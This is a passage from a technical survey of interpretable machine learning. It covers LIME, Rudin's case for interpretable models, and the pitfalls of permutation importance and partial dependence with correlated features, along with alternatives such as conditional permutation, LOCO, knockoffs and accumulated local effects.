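as small as possible. The coefficients of g are the explanation.

For the newsgroup classifier, the words with large coefficients included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were about atheism. The held-out posts came from the same collection, so the classifier's accuracy on them did not reveal the problem.

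LIME's output also depends on choices unrelated to the model, such as how quickly the weights fall with distance. Because the copies are random, two runs can give different coefficients. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warned users not to overlook such uncertainty. In 2017 Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published SHAP, which applies Shapley values to single predictions.

Governments added money and legal pressure. In 2016 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, invited proposals for a program called Explainable Artificial Intelligence. The European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation the same year, and some scholars read it as creating a "right to explanation" for people affected by automated decisions. The law's articles entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved", a phrase open to interpretation. In February 2025 the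 EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about a credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, that people can demand an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Giving them a complex formula is not enough. The right does not extend to an explanation of what causes people to default.

### Lipton's criticism

As the number of papers grew, Lipton (2016) complained in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that researchers used "interpretability" as if it had an agreed technical meaning. Some wanted to trust a model, others to discover causes or check for discrimination, and a method that serves one aim may not serve another.

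Lipton distinguished transparency from post hoc explanation and identified three kinds of transparency. A person may be able to work through the whole model, understand each of its parts, or know that the training algorithm will reliably find a solution. A person can't work through a linear model with thousands of features, or understand each part of one built on heavily processed features. A small neural network can therefore be more transparent than a large linear model.

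Even when people can read a model, its coefficients may mislead them. Lipton gives the example of a linear model of flu risk, in which the coefficient on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. People in those groups may be both more likely to get vaccinated and more vulnerable to flu. Yule faced the same problem with out-relief.

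Lipton was also wary of post hoc explanations, because developers might optimize them to be plausible instead of true. People also give plausible but false explanations, as when admissions officers have cited qualities like "leadership" for decisions that were discriminatory.

### Should black boxes be explained or replaced?

Rudin (2018) argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that courts, hospitals and others making serious decisions should use inherently interpretable models instead of explanations of black boxes. An explanation that matched the black box perfectly would itself be a readable model, so nobody would need the black box. Any other explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the black box 90 percent of the time, the user does not know which cases make up the other 10 percent.

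A surrogate can also match the predictions while using different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race had an effect after adjusting for age and criminal history, and concluded that COMPAS depends on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race. If COMPAS uses them in a nonlinear way, a linear surrogate can make up the difference by giving weight to race, even if COMPAS makes no use of it. (ProPublica also reported that the program's errors fell unequally on black and white defendants, a finding that does not depend on the surrogate.)

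Rudin's other main argument was that black boxes are often unnecessary. A model with three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predicted rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. If each input has an independent 1 percent chance of being mistyped, about 73 percent of forms with 130 inputs contain at least one error. Rudin criticized DARPA's announcement for a chart, without units or supporting data, that showed accuracy falling as explainability rises. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's power grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 percent in performance, but readable models exposed mistakes in the data, and correcting those mistakes improved the predictions considerably.

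There is some evidence that Breiman compared forests with unnecessarily weak trees. On a standard test problem, Rudin, Chen and colleagues report that CART built a tree with 16 end points and a test accuracy of 69.4 percent. A newer algorithm that searches over whole trees, instead of making one greedy split at a time, found a tree with 9 end points and an accuracy of 73.2 percent.

Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at the company Fair, Isaac, told Breiman in 2001 that the Occam dilemma was avoidable. His interpretable scorecard had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman replied that this was an exception. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that it is the norm whenever outcomes are noisy (cases with identical features can turn out differently). Noise makes complex models generalize worse, which leads analysts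 to choose simpler classes of model. It also leaves many models performing about equally well. If this group of models, called the Rashomon set, is large, and simple functions can approximate complex ones closely enough, the set probably contains a simple model.

Breiman's results partly fit this account. The forest was barely more accurate than a single tree at predicting diabetes, where even the best predictions were often wrong, but it was much more accurate at recognizing letters, where the right answer is rarely in doubt. Rudin accepts that complex neural networks dominate vision and language, which she classes as problems with little noise. Her argument is therefore strongest for data such as medical and criminal records, and it doesn't remove the need to explain image and language models.

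Molnar (2022), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretable Machine Learning*, replied that Rudin's objection concerns the choice of model, not the use of post hoc methods. He agreed that analysts should always test interpretable models, and should choose a black box only if it performs better by a relevant margin. But a readable rule list may not show a feature's average effect, which a partial dependence plot can estimate. Lipton had warned that insisting on transparency to win doctors' trust could conflict with improving patients' health if an opaque model predicted better.

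The Rashomon effect supports Rudin's case because when many models are about equally good, it is easier to find one that people can read. But the other equally accurate models may rely on different features, so reading the chosen model shows how it makes decisions but not which features matter in the world. Rudin herself recommends against drawing causal conclusions from any single model.

### The stocktaking of 2020

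In their 2020 survey, Molnar and colleagues judged that the field had reached a first "state of readiness". Researchers had consolidated the terminology and learned much about the weaknesses of individual methods. The main methods were available in free software such as iml and DALEX for R, and Alibi and InterpretML for Python. Some startups specialized in interpretability, and large technology companies sold tools for it.

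The survey also listed problems that better software would not solve. Most methods reported a feature's importance as a single number with no estimate of uncertainty, and analysts who tested dozens of features rarely corrected for the chance that some would look important by luck. When features were dependent, it was unclear how to divide credit among them, and many methods evaluated models on unrealistic combinations of values. Proposed fixes changed the meaning of the result. Scientists usually wanted a causal interpretation, but it was unclear when a model justified one. The survey also called for a definition of interpretability and for more attention to the people who receive explanations and to how institutions use them.

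The term "readiness" therefore suited the tools better than the conclusions people drew from them. Pearson and Yule were already familiar with the problems of dependence and causation.

### From input features to the inside of language models

Some later research addressed the items on that list. Molnar's thesis compared explanations to descriptive statistics, since explanations summarize a model without any measure of uncertainty, and proposed ways to add such measures to partial dependence and permutation importance. *Revisiting Rashomon* (D'Amour, 2021) connected Breiman's multiplicity of models to work on "underspecification" in realistic machine learning systems, where models with equally good test scores process the data in substantially different ways.

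Most of the new attention, however, went to large language models. In September 2024, Bau wrote that systems such as ChatGPT were driving interest in the whole subject, and that the current question was how these huge networks work. Methods that score input features answer only part of that question. Rudin, Chen and colleagues had compared heat maps over images to an estate agent who says that a price depends on the roof and the backyard, but not how. A score for each word in a prompt has the same shortcoming, which matters more when the model writes a program or works through a proof.

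Many researchers therefore turned to what happens between input and output. They use tools such as sparse autoencoders to look for internal features, which are patterns in a network's activations. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes this in its subtitle as a move from explaining behavior to interpreting representations and algorithms. Bau points out an earlier example in the 1986 backpropagation paper. The researchers trained a small network to detect symmetrical rows of pixels, then inspected its weights and found an algorithm they could understand.

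Work on ordinary input features has also continued. *Null importance* and *Feature salience*, for example, date from 2026. Hospitals, banks and scientists still fit models to tables of features, and most of the methods they use to explain these models work by changing the values in those tables.

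## What goes wrong when an explanation changes one feature and holds the others fixed?

Many explanation methods change one column of the data and leave the others alone. They are quick to compute because they never retrain the model. Hooker and Mentch (2019) call them "permute-and-predict" methods and argue in *Please Stop Permuting Features: An Explanation and Alternatives* that they can be highly misleading when features are dependent.

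### Permutation importance, individual curves and partial dependence

Breiman introduced permutation importance for random forests in 2001. To compute it for one feature:

1. Run the model on N cases with known outcomes and average the loss.
2. Shuffle the feature's column, so that each case receives the value of a randomly chosen case.
3. Run the same model on the altered table and average the loss again.
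4. Subtract the first average from the second. Repeat with new shuffles and average the results.

If L is the loss and xᵢ* is case i with its shuffled value, then

permutation importance = (1/N) Σ [L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ*)) − L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))].

We can apply the earlier equation, which predicts mathematics grades from Portuguese grades, to two invented students. One has 15 in Portuguese and 13 in mathematics, and the other has 10 and 8. The model predicts mathematics grades of 12.35 and 8.50, so the mean squared error is 0.34. If the two students swap Portuguese grades, their predictions also swap, and the error rises to 19.6.

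An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve shows the effect of a feature on one case. The analyst sets the feature to each of a range of values v, keeps the case's other features as they are, and plots the predictions:

ICEᵢ(v) = f(xᵢ with the feature set to v).

A partial dependence plot is the average of these curves over all cases:

PD(v) = (1/N) Σ f(xᵢ with the feature set to v).

A partial dependence plot shows an average, which can hide opposite effects in different cases. Molnar and colleagues simulated an outcome that rises by 6 for each unit of one feature in half of the cases and falls by 6 in the other half, depending on a second feature. The partial dependence plot for the first feature is almost flat, as if the feature had no effect, but some of the curves for individual cases clearly rise and others fall.

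### Cases that do not occur

Shuffling a feature's column preserves its marginal distribution but destroys its dependence on the other features. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a model that includes both gender and pregnancy status. Suppose a data set has 50 men and 50 women, and four of the women are pregnant. Shuffling the pregnancy column is equally likely to assign each pregnancy to a man or a woman, so it produces two pregnant men on average. To compute its value for pregnancy, a partial dependence plot sets all 100 people to pregnant, so half of the predictions it averages are for pregnant men.

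The training data contain no pregnant men, so the model's prediction for one depends on how the learning algorithm extrapolates. Permutation importance gives these extrapolated predictions the same weight as predictions for realistic cases.

Molnar and colleagues point out that partial dependence plots can extrapolate even when features are independent. Many programs space the values v evenly between a feature's minimum and maximum. If a few incomes in the data are very large, most of these values fall between them and the ordinary incomes, where there is hardly any data. Using values that occur in the data avoids this problem, but not the one caused by dependent features.

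### A simulation with a known equation

An unrealistic case does no harm if the model happens to handle it well. To find out how much harm there is in practice, Hooker and Mentch simulated data from an equation they had chosen:

y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + 0x₆ + 0.5x₇ + 0.8x₈ + 1.2x₉ + 1.5x₁₀ + noise.

Each feature is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.1. All the features are independent except x₁ and x₂. To generate these two, the researchers drew pairs of normally distributed numbers with a correlation of either 0 or 0.9 and converted each number to its percentile.

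They generated 2,000 cases at a time and trained a random forest, a neural network with 20 hidden units and a linear regression. They then ranked the features by permutation importance and averaged the ranks over repeated simulations. (The text gives 50 simulations and a figure caption gives 10 models, a discrepancy that survives in the revised paper.)

With a correlation of 0, all three kinds of model ranked the features by their coefficients, with x₁ to x₅ tied. With a correlation of 0.9 and the same equation generating the outcome, the linear regression produced the same ranking. But the forest and the neural network ranked x₁ and x₂ above x₃, x₄ and x₅, whose coefficients equal theirs, and often above x₉, which has a larger one.

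A correlation of 0.9 is high, so the researchers also tried weaker correlations and samples of 100 to 5,000 cases. This time they gave x₁ and x₂ coefficients of 0.8, which should rank them below x₃, x₄ and x₅. In small samples, any correlation made the pair look more important than those three. Larger samples removed the effect of weak correlations but not of strong ones. If rank 1 is the least important feature, the pair's average rank should have been 4, but it never fell below 5 when the correlation was strong.

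*Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2019), the revised version of the study, describes how this could affect an analysis. Researchers with many features often discard the least important one, retrain the model and repeat. If importance is inflated for correlated features, this procedure can keep a whole group of them, even though each adds little to the rest, and discard features that predict better.

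Shuffling and retraining can rank features differently in real data, as with the earlier forest for daily bicycle rentals. When Hooker and Mentch predicted hourly rentals from 14 features, temperature ranked high by the software's default permutation importance, but low when they retrained the forest after shuffling. Nobody knows the true equation for bicycle rentals, so this comparison can't show which measure is right.

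### Why the linear regression was unaffected

In a linear regression, replacing a feature's old value with a new one changes the prediction by b × (new value − old value), where b is the coefficient. Least squares also leaves errors that are uncorrelated with the features in the training data. With squared error as the loss, Hooker and Mentch show that the expected result of shuffling is

permutation importance = 2b² × variance of the feature.

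The 2 appears because the squared difference between two randomly paired values is, on average, twice the variance. A feature spread evenly between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12. The formula does not include correlation between features, so it gives the following values for the simulation whether or not x₁ and x₂ are correlated.

| Feature | Coefficient | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|
| x₁₀ | 1.5 | 0.375 |
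| x₉ | 1.2 | 0.240 |
| x₁ to x₅ | 1 | 0.167 |
| x₈ | 0.8 | 0.107 |
| x₇ | 0.5 | 0.042 |
| x₆ | 0 | 0 |

The regression still has to predict for cases that never occur, such as a high x₁ with a low x₂. It does so correctly because the true relationship is linear everywhere and the regression fits a linear function. With real data, analysts seldom know that the form they assumed also holds where they have no observations.

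A regression with more flexible terms can extrapolate very badly. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear regression to a standard data set of 506 Boston house values, measured in thousands of dollars. The regression included a term for every pair of features and explained about 92 percent of the variance in test data, more than their neural network or random forest.

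Shuffling one feature, the share of land zoned for large plots, raised the regression's mean squared error by about 220. Always guessing the average house value would have given an error of only 84.3, the variance of the values. When the replacement values were drawn to fit the other features, the error rose by only 0.72. SHAP also combines feature values from different cases, and for one house worth $8,800, some of these combinations led the model to predict a price of about minus $1 million.

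### Inside a forest

Hooker and Mentch explain the forest's behavior with a smaller example, in which y = x₁ + noise and x₂ is irrelevant. The two features again have a correlation of 0.9, so the training cases lie close to the diagonal of a square. The shuffled cases fill the whole square, including the two corners where one feature is high and the other low.

A decision tree's questions sort each case into a final group, called a leaf, and the tree predicts the average outcome of the training cases in that leaf. Near the diagonal, x₂ predicts the outcome almost as well as x₁, so some of the forest's randomized trees split on x₂.

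Suppose, for example, that x₁ and x₂ are nearly equal, and that each tree in a simplified forest splits once at 0.5, half of the trees on x₁ and half on x₂. Whichever feature a tree splits on, the average outcome is about 0.25 for cases below the split and about 0.75 for cases above it. The two kinds of tree almost always agree on realistic cases.

If both features are 0.9 and shuffling changes x₂ to 0.1, trees that split on x₁ still predict 0.75, but trees that split on x₂ now predict 0.25. The forest's prediction falls from 0.75 to 0.5. The expected outcome is still 0.9 because x₂ has no effect on it, so the error rises and x₂ appears important.

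Partial dependence plots are distorted too. In this forest, the plots for x₁ and x₂ are identical, each rising from 0.375 to 0.625. A plot of the true relationship would rise from 0 to 1 for x₁ and stay flat for x₂.

In this example, x₂ gains importance by standing in for x₁, but that does not explain why both features gained importance in the ten-feature simulation. Hooker and Mentch attribute this to the stronger joint signal of correlated features, which attracts more splits. When x₁ rises by one unit, x₂ typically rises by about 0.9, so the outcome rises by about 1.9 in total, compared with 1.5 for a one-unit rise in x₁₀. A tree that evaluates features one at a time will therefore tend to split on x₁ or x₂ before x₁₀, even though x₁₀ has a larger coefficient.

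Neural networks fail differently from trees. Hooker and Mentch trained 100 networks on data from the two-feature example, and the networks' predictions varied much more in the empty corners than near the training data. Shuffling a feature moves cases into those corners, where the erratic predictions add to the error.

How much a given type of model is affected varies from case to case. Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the ten-feature simulation 50 times and also found inflated scores for x₁ and x₂ in the forest, but their neural network's scores stayed close to the values in the table. The network's mean squared error was about 0.01, compared with 0.12 for the forest. Since 0.01 is the variance of the noise, the network had essentially learned the true equation.

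With the Boston house values, the forest was the least affected of the three models, plausibly because a forest averages outcomes from its training data and can't predict a price outside their range. For the neural network, shuffling access to highways without regard to the other features made its importance about 300 percent higher than shuffling that preserved its relationship with them. An analyst therefore can't rule out the problem by choosing a particular type of model or checking that its test error is low.

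### Are the higher scores wrong?

Researchers in bioinformatics, who often use random forests to search for relevant genes, had noticed problems with permutation importance years earlier. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007), in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, simulated 120 cases with five features unrelated to the outcome. Over 1,000 runs, the average permutation importance of each feature was close to zero. But the scores varied most for a feature with 20 categories, so it could look important by chance in any single analysis, a problem that can occur even when features are independent.

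Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008) reported in *Conditional variable importance for random forests* that importance scores favor correlated features, both because trees are more likely to split on them and because shuffling a feature without regard to the others raises its score further.

Nicodemus, Malley and colleagues (2010), in *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation*, investigated the preference for correlated features in tree building. They simulated twelve features, four of which had pairwise correlations of 0.9. Of these four, x₄ had a coefficient of zero and the others had coefficients of 5, 5 and 2. A regression on x₄ alone gives it a coefficient of 0.9 × (5 + 5 + 2) = 10.8, because x₄ acts as a proxy for the other three. Its correlation with the outcome was 0.79, while an independent feature with a coefficient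 of −5 had a correlation of only −0.36.

A tree's first split compares features one at a time, so the trees often began with one of the four correlated features. As a result, x₄ received a higher importance score than independent features whose coefficients were also zero. The scores came closer to the coefficients when the trees could choose among eight features at each split instead of one or three. Correlation hardly inflated the scores when none of the twelve features affected the outcome.

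Nicodemus and colleagues concluded that whether this counts as bias depends on the application. Neighboring genetic markers are often correlated, so high scores for a whole cluster may help a geneticist find the stretch of DNA that contains a disease variant. The same scores would mislead someone who wanted to know which marker in the cluster matters.

The score mixes two kinds of association. A regression on x₄ alone would measure its unconditional association with the outcome, and a regression on all twelve features would measure its conditional association. Nicodemus and colleagues found that the forest's scores lay between the two, at a point that depended on how many features the trees could choose from. An analyst therefore can't tell how much of a high score comes from the feature itself.

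### A test for extrapolation

Methods that respect the dependence between features, or that retrain the model, can be slow. Foote and Krizanc (2025), in *TRIP*, therefore propose a test to show whether ordinary permutation importance is good enough for a given forest. It measures how far shuffling moves the cases from the training data that the forest uses to predict them:

1. Add a baseline feature of random numbers to the data, and train the forest. The baseline is independent of every other feature.
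2. Shuffle one feature. For each altered case, compute its average distance from the training cases in the leaves that it reaches.
3. Do the same after shuffling the baseline instead, and average the difference between the two distances over all cases.
4. Randomly swap the labels "feature" and "baseline" within each case's pair of distances, and recompute the average difference. Repeat this many times.
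5. Report the share of random results that are more extreme than the real one. This is the p-value, and a small one indicates that shuffling the feature makes the forest extrapolate.

Foote and Krizanc simulated 500 cases with eight features, each with a coefficient of 1. Two of the features had a correlation of 0.75, and the rest were independent. The test for dependence gave p-values between about 0.0001 and 0.0002 for the correlated pair, and a median p-value well above 0.5 for each of the others. It also detected the dependence between two uncorrelated features, the sine and cosine of the same random angle.

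In another simulation, six of the eight features formed two correlated groups of three. Permutation importance ranked the two independent features last, while the conditional version, which Foote and Krizanc used as the standard of comparison, ranked them first.

With a correlation of 0.25, the p-values mostly lay between 0.3 and 0.8, and the importance scores were only slightly inflated. Foote and Krizanc advise against treating 0.05 as a strict threshold, since even slight inflation can change the order of features with similar scores. A low p-value is evidence that the forest extrapolates, but it does not measure how much the extrapolation distorts the importance score, because a forest could extrapolate a long way and still predict well.

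The test also fails when there are many features. In many dimensions, all distances become similar, so shuffling a dependent feature no longer moves cases noticeably further than shuffling the baseline. Foote and Krizanc saw the p-values rise as they increased the number of features from 10 to 250, with samples of up to 150 cases. This is a serious limitation for genetics. One of their data sets, on prostate cancer, has 12,600 genes. They kept the 630 that varied most and combined them into seven components, but three of the seven still showed signs of extrapolation.

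### When unrealistic inputs are appropriate

All these criticisms assume that the analyst wants to learn about the process that generated the data. Hooker and colleagues say so, and distinguish this aim from a "model audit", which only describes how a fixed model behaves. In an audit, the simplified forest's partial dependence plot for x₂ is correct, because half of the trees split on x₂ and changing it changes the prediction.

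Molnar and colleagues argue that extrapolation can be the right way to measure how sensitive a model is to a feature outside the range of its data. Changing one feature independently of the others isolates the model's use of that feature, and a feature the model doesn't use always scores zero. Models also receive unrealistic inputs in practice. If a clerk ticks the wrong box, a hospital's model may be given a record of a pregnant man, and the hospital would want to know what the model predicts.

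This defense works better for individual predictions than for averages. Shuffling creates records of pregnant men at a rate that depends on how common men and pregnancies are in the data, not on how often clerks make mistakes. A permutation importance of 0.2 therefore does not measure how much harm such mistakes would do at the hospital. Because these explanations rely on unrealistic inputs, they can also be deliberately manipulated.

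Individual curves can show which inputs are plausible and which are not. Hooker and Mentch drew each curve as a solid line over the values that were plausible given the case's other features, and as a broken line elsewhere. In the two-feature example, the curves followed the true relationship fairly well where data supported them, but could depart from it widely elsewhere. They could work out the plausible range because they had generated the data themselves. With real data, an analyst would first have to estimate how the features depend on one another.

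## Do methods that respect the dependence between features fix this?

An analyst can avoid creating cases that never occur by drawing realistic replacement values, retraining the model without the feature, or changing the feature by only a small amount. These methods largely avoid extrapolation, but most of them measure something different from permutation importance.

### Conditional permutation

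Strobl and colleagues proposed conditional permutation importance for random forests in 2008. It works like ordinary permutation importance, except that each case receives a new value drawn from the feature's distribution among cases with the same values for the other features. In the example of gender and pregnancy, an analyst would shuffle pregnancy values only among women, so no man would be recorded as pregnant.

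With continuous features, hardly any two cases match exactly, so the analyst has to model how the feature depends on the others. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, describe a simple way to do this:

1. Predict the feature from the other features with a regression.
2. Record each case's residual, the gap between its actual value and the prediction.
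3. Give each case a new value, made of its own prediction plus the residual of a randomly chosen case.
4. Run the original model on the new values and measure the rise in error.

Suppose two standard normal features have a correlation of 0.9. The regression predicts x₁ as 0.9x₂, and the residuals have a variance of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. For a case with x₂ = 2, nearly all the new values of x₁ lie between 0.9 and 2.7. Ordinary shuffling would give that case a negative x₁ half the time.

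This version assumes that the residuals have the same spread everywhere. The R package *xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026) offers several alternatives. One treats the features as jointly normal, which is fast but works only for continuous features. Others use decision trees or forests, which also handle categorical features, although the forests take more computation.

A bad model of the features can produce unrealistic cases again. But Reyero Lobo and colleagues report that a feature that adds no information still scores close to zero if either the model of the features or the model of the outcome is good.

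### Leaving a feature out and retraining

Another approach is to delete the feature's column, train a new model and see how much worse it predicts. Jing Lei and colleagues developed statistical tests for this measure in 2018 under the name leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO ("covariate" is another word for feature):

LOCO = error of the model trained without the feature − error of the full model.

Neither model receives an altered case. The drawback is the retraining, since a data set with 300 features requires 301 models. If the learning algorithm has a random element, the analyst should train each model several times.

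Hooker and Mentch also tried shuffling the column instead of deleting it before retraining. The new model has as many features as the old one, which makes the two easier to compare statistically.

### A case worked by hand

Suppose the true equation is

y = x₁ + x₂ + noise,

where x₁ and x₂ each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Suppose also that the model has learned this equation exactly and that the loss is squared error.

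- Under ordinary permutation, the formula for linear models gives x₁ an importance of 2 × 1² × 1 = 2.
- Under conditional permutation, only the variance that x₂ leaves unexplained counts, so the importance is 2 × 0.19 = 0.38.
- When x₁ is missing, the retrained model predicts 1.9x₂, because x₂ also carries most of the information about x₁. The error rises only by the unexplained part of x₁, which is 0.19.

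The last two figures differ by the same factor of two as in the formula for linear models. This is because conditional permutation replaces x₁ with another random draw, while the retrained model in effect replaces it with its average given x₂. Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that this factor holds for any relationship, linear or not, if the loss is squared error and the models are the best possible predictors.

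In practice the methods also tend to rank features similarly. Hooker and Mentch found that conditional permutation and three kinds of retraining gave similar rankings of the ten features in their simulation, for random forests, neural networks and linear regressions. The choice between resampling and retraining therefore depends mostly on computation and estimation error.

The table shows what happens as the correlation changes while the equation stays the same.

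| Correlation | Permuting x₁ | Conditionally permuting x₁ | Leaving out x₁ | Leaving out both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 3.98 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

When the correlation reaches 1, removing either feature alone doesn't make the model less accurate, so each has a conditional importance of zero. But an analyst who discarded every feature with a score of zero would remove both, and the model couldn't predict anything.

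Ordinary permutation isn't reliable at that point either. The model f(x) = 2x₁ would predict just as well as x₁ + x₂, but permutation would then give x₁ an importance of 8 and x₂ an importance of 0.

The conditional methods therefore remove extrapolation by measuring something different. Permutation importance measures how much a particular model relies on x₁, while the conditional methods measure what x₁ adds once x₂ is known. In a model of house prices, for example, the number of rooms and the floor area carry much of the same information. Reyero Lobo and colleagues point out that someone interested in unique contributions may want to give both features less importance for this reason, while someone who only wants useful predictors may not.

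The loss of importance can be severe even when the correlation is below 1. Raskutti and colleagues simulated an outcome that depended on three pairs of nearly identical features and added twelve noise features. When they left out one feature at a time and retrained boosted trees, none of the six relevant features scored much higher than the noise features.

Isabella Verdinelli and Larry Wasserman proposed dividing a feature's LOCO score by the part of its variance that the other features don't explain. In the worked case this gives 0.19 / 0.19 = 1, the square of the coefficient, and the result is the same at any correlation below 1. At a correlation of exactly 1 the ratio becomes 0 / 0, and at correlations just below 1 the analyst has to divide one small, uncertain number by another.

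### Importance for groups of features

Scoring dependent features together is a more direct response. The analyst can leave out the whole group and retrain, as in the last column of the table, or shuffle the group's columns as a block, so that each case gets all of the group's values from a single donor case. In the worked example, shuffling the pair as a block gives an importance of 2 × 3.8 = 7.6.

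Scores for single features can't replace this calculation. If the correlation in the worked case were −0.9 instead of 0.9, x₁ and x₂ would each still have scores of 2, 0.38 and 0.19. But the two features would mostly cancel each other out, and leaving out both would raise the error by only 0.2 instead of 3.8. Hooker and Mentch say the most reliable check they know is to remove or shuffle pairs of features and then retrain.

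However, with 300 features there are 44,850 possible pairs and far more groups of three or more. Analysts therefore usually have to choose the groups using what they know about the subject, such as by putting neighboring genetic markers together.

### Knockoffs

Rina Foygel Barber and Emmanuel Candès introduced knockoffs in 2015 for a related task, selecting relevant features with a known rate of error. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature, built without looking at the outcome. In Candès and colleagues' 2018 version, swapping any set of features with their knockoffs must not change the joint distribution of all the features and knockoffs.

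The analyst fits a model to the real features and the knockoffs together, then subtracts each knockoff's score from the score of its real feature. A common score is the size of the coefficient in a lasso, a linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero. If a feature adds no information once the others are known, it and its knockoff are equally likely to have the higher score.

The number of features that lose to their knockoffs therefore estimates how many win by chance. Suppose 40 features beat their knockoffs by some margin, and 3 knockoffs beat their originals by as much. Then about 3 of the 40 features probably won by chance. The analyst can adjust the margin to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of selected features that add nothing. This guarantee holds even in small samples.

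The knockoff method requires knowing the joint distribution of the features, which analysts usually have to estimate. It also targets conditional association, so, like LOCO, it can miss relevant features that duplicate each other. If x₁ always equals x₂, the swapping condition forces the knockoff of x₁ to equal x₂, and hence x₁ itself. The same holds for x₂. Neither feature can score higher than its identical knockoff, so the method would select neither.

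In a simulation by Raskutti and colleagues, each relevant feature had a highly correlated companion that did not affect the outcome. Knockoffs gave the companions scores near zero, while ranking features by their simple correlation with the outcome placed the companions high. The separation between relevant features and companions improved as the samples grew from 50 to 5,000 cases.

### Accumulated local effects

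The methods so far measure importance. For plots of a feature's effect, Daniel Apley and Jingyu Zhu proposed accumulated local effects (ALE) as an alternative to partial dependence. For a continuous feature x₁, the curve at a value v is

ALE(v) = ∫ E[∂f/∂x₁ | x₁ = z] dz, with z running from the lowest value up to v.

Here ∂f/∂x₁ is the slope of the prediction as x₁ changes and the other features stay fixed. The formula averages this slope over the cases that really have a value near z, and then adds up the averages. In practice, the analyst does the following:

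1. Divide the range of x₁ into intervals that each contain some cases.
2. For each case in an interval, predict once with x₁ at the interval's upper end and once with x₁ at its lower end, and subtract.
3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from left to right.

Each case moves by at most the width of its interval, so the changed cases stay close to the data. The method needs only two predictions per case and no additional model.

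ALE also avoids a problem with a simpler repair, which is to plot the average prediction among cases whose x₁ is near v. In the worked case, that plot would have a slope of 1.9, which includes the effect of x₂ because x₂ rises along with x₁. An ALE curve has a slope of 1, because ALE compares two predictions for the same case before averaging.

ALE still describes the model, not the process behind the data. In the simplified forest of the previous section, the ALE curve for the irrelevant feature x₂ rises by 0.25 at the split, as the partial dependence plot does, because the forest responds to x₂ even where there are plenty of data. A flat ALE curve can also hide opposite effects in different cases, as a flat partial dependence plot can.

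### Which kind of association does each method detect?

An analyst who wants to learn about the data has to know what a nonzero score implies. Ewald and colleagues derived conditions for interpreting the scores from the main methods. The table gives the conditions for four methods, along with the score each assigns to x₁ in the worked case at a correlation of 0.9.

| Method | A nonzero score shows | Provided that | Score of x₁ |
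|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the feature alone | Unconditional association | The model is the best possible | 3.61 |
| Ordinary permutation | Unconditional association | The feature is independent of the others among cases with the same outcome | 2 |
| Conditional permutation | Conditional association | The replacement values have the correct distribution | 0.38 |
| Leaving out and retraining | Conditional association | Both models are the best possible | 0.19 |

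Training on x₁ alone means comparing the resulting model with a constant prediction. In the worked example, x₁ alone explains 3.61 of the 3.8 units of variance that the two features can explain together, but it adds only 0.19 to a model that already includes x₂. The Shapley value is the average of these two figures, 1.9, which is half the total.

A score of zero doesn't rule out an association between a feature and the outcome. Suppose one feature determines an outcome's average and another determines only how widely the outcome varies. The best model under squared error ignores the second feature, so every method that alters or removes that feature gives it a score of zero. To rule out an association, an analyst needs a loss that rewards predicting the outcome's whole distribution, and a model that predicts that distribution perfectly.

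The condition for ordinary permutation is hard to meet, and Ewald and colleagues show how badly the method can fail without it. Suppose x₂ always equals x₁, both are unrelated to y, and the model is f(x) = x₁ − x₂. The model always predicts 0, which is the best possible prediction if y has a mean of 0. If x₁ and y each have a variance of 1, shuffling x₁ raises the mean squared error from 1 to 3. This gives x₁ an importance of 2, although it has no association of either kind with y.

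Similarly, in their simulation of 10,000 cases, a linear model with terms for pairs of features explained 99.7 percent of the variance in the test data but contained the term 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂ for two nearly identical features unrelated to the outcome. This term is close to zero for unshuffled cases, but shuffling either feature makes the two values differ, so the term changes the model's predictions.

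In the same simulation, a feature that helps to generate the outcome can have a very small conditional score. The equation was y = x₄ + x₅ + x₄x₅ + noise, and x₃ was almost a copy of x₄. Ewald and colleagues list only x₅ as conditionally associated with the outcome. Strictly, x₄ is too, since x₃ doesn't determine it completely, but leaving out x₄ would increase prediction error only about one hundredth as much as leaving out x₅.

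### Does permutation importance detect conditional association after all?

Reyero Lobo and colleagues dispute the entry for ordinary permutation. They argue that the model is an approximation to the best predictor rather than an arbitrary function, and that the best predictor ignores features that add nothing. They prove that for the best predictor, permutation importance is zero exactly when the feature has no conditional association with the outcome. The proof assumes that the noise is independent of the features, or an equivalent condition for yes-or-no outcomes, and that no feature is an exact function of the others.

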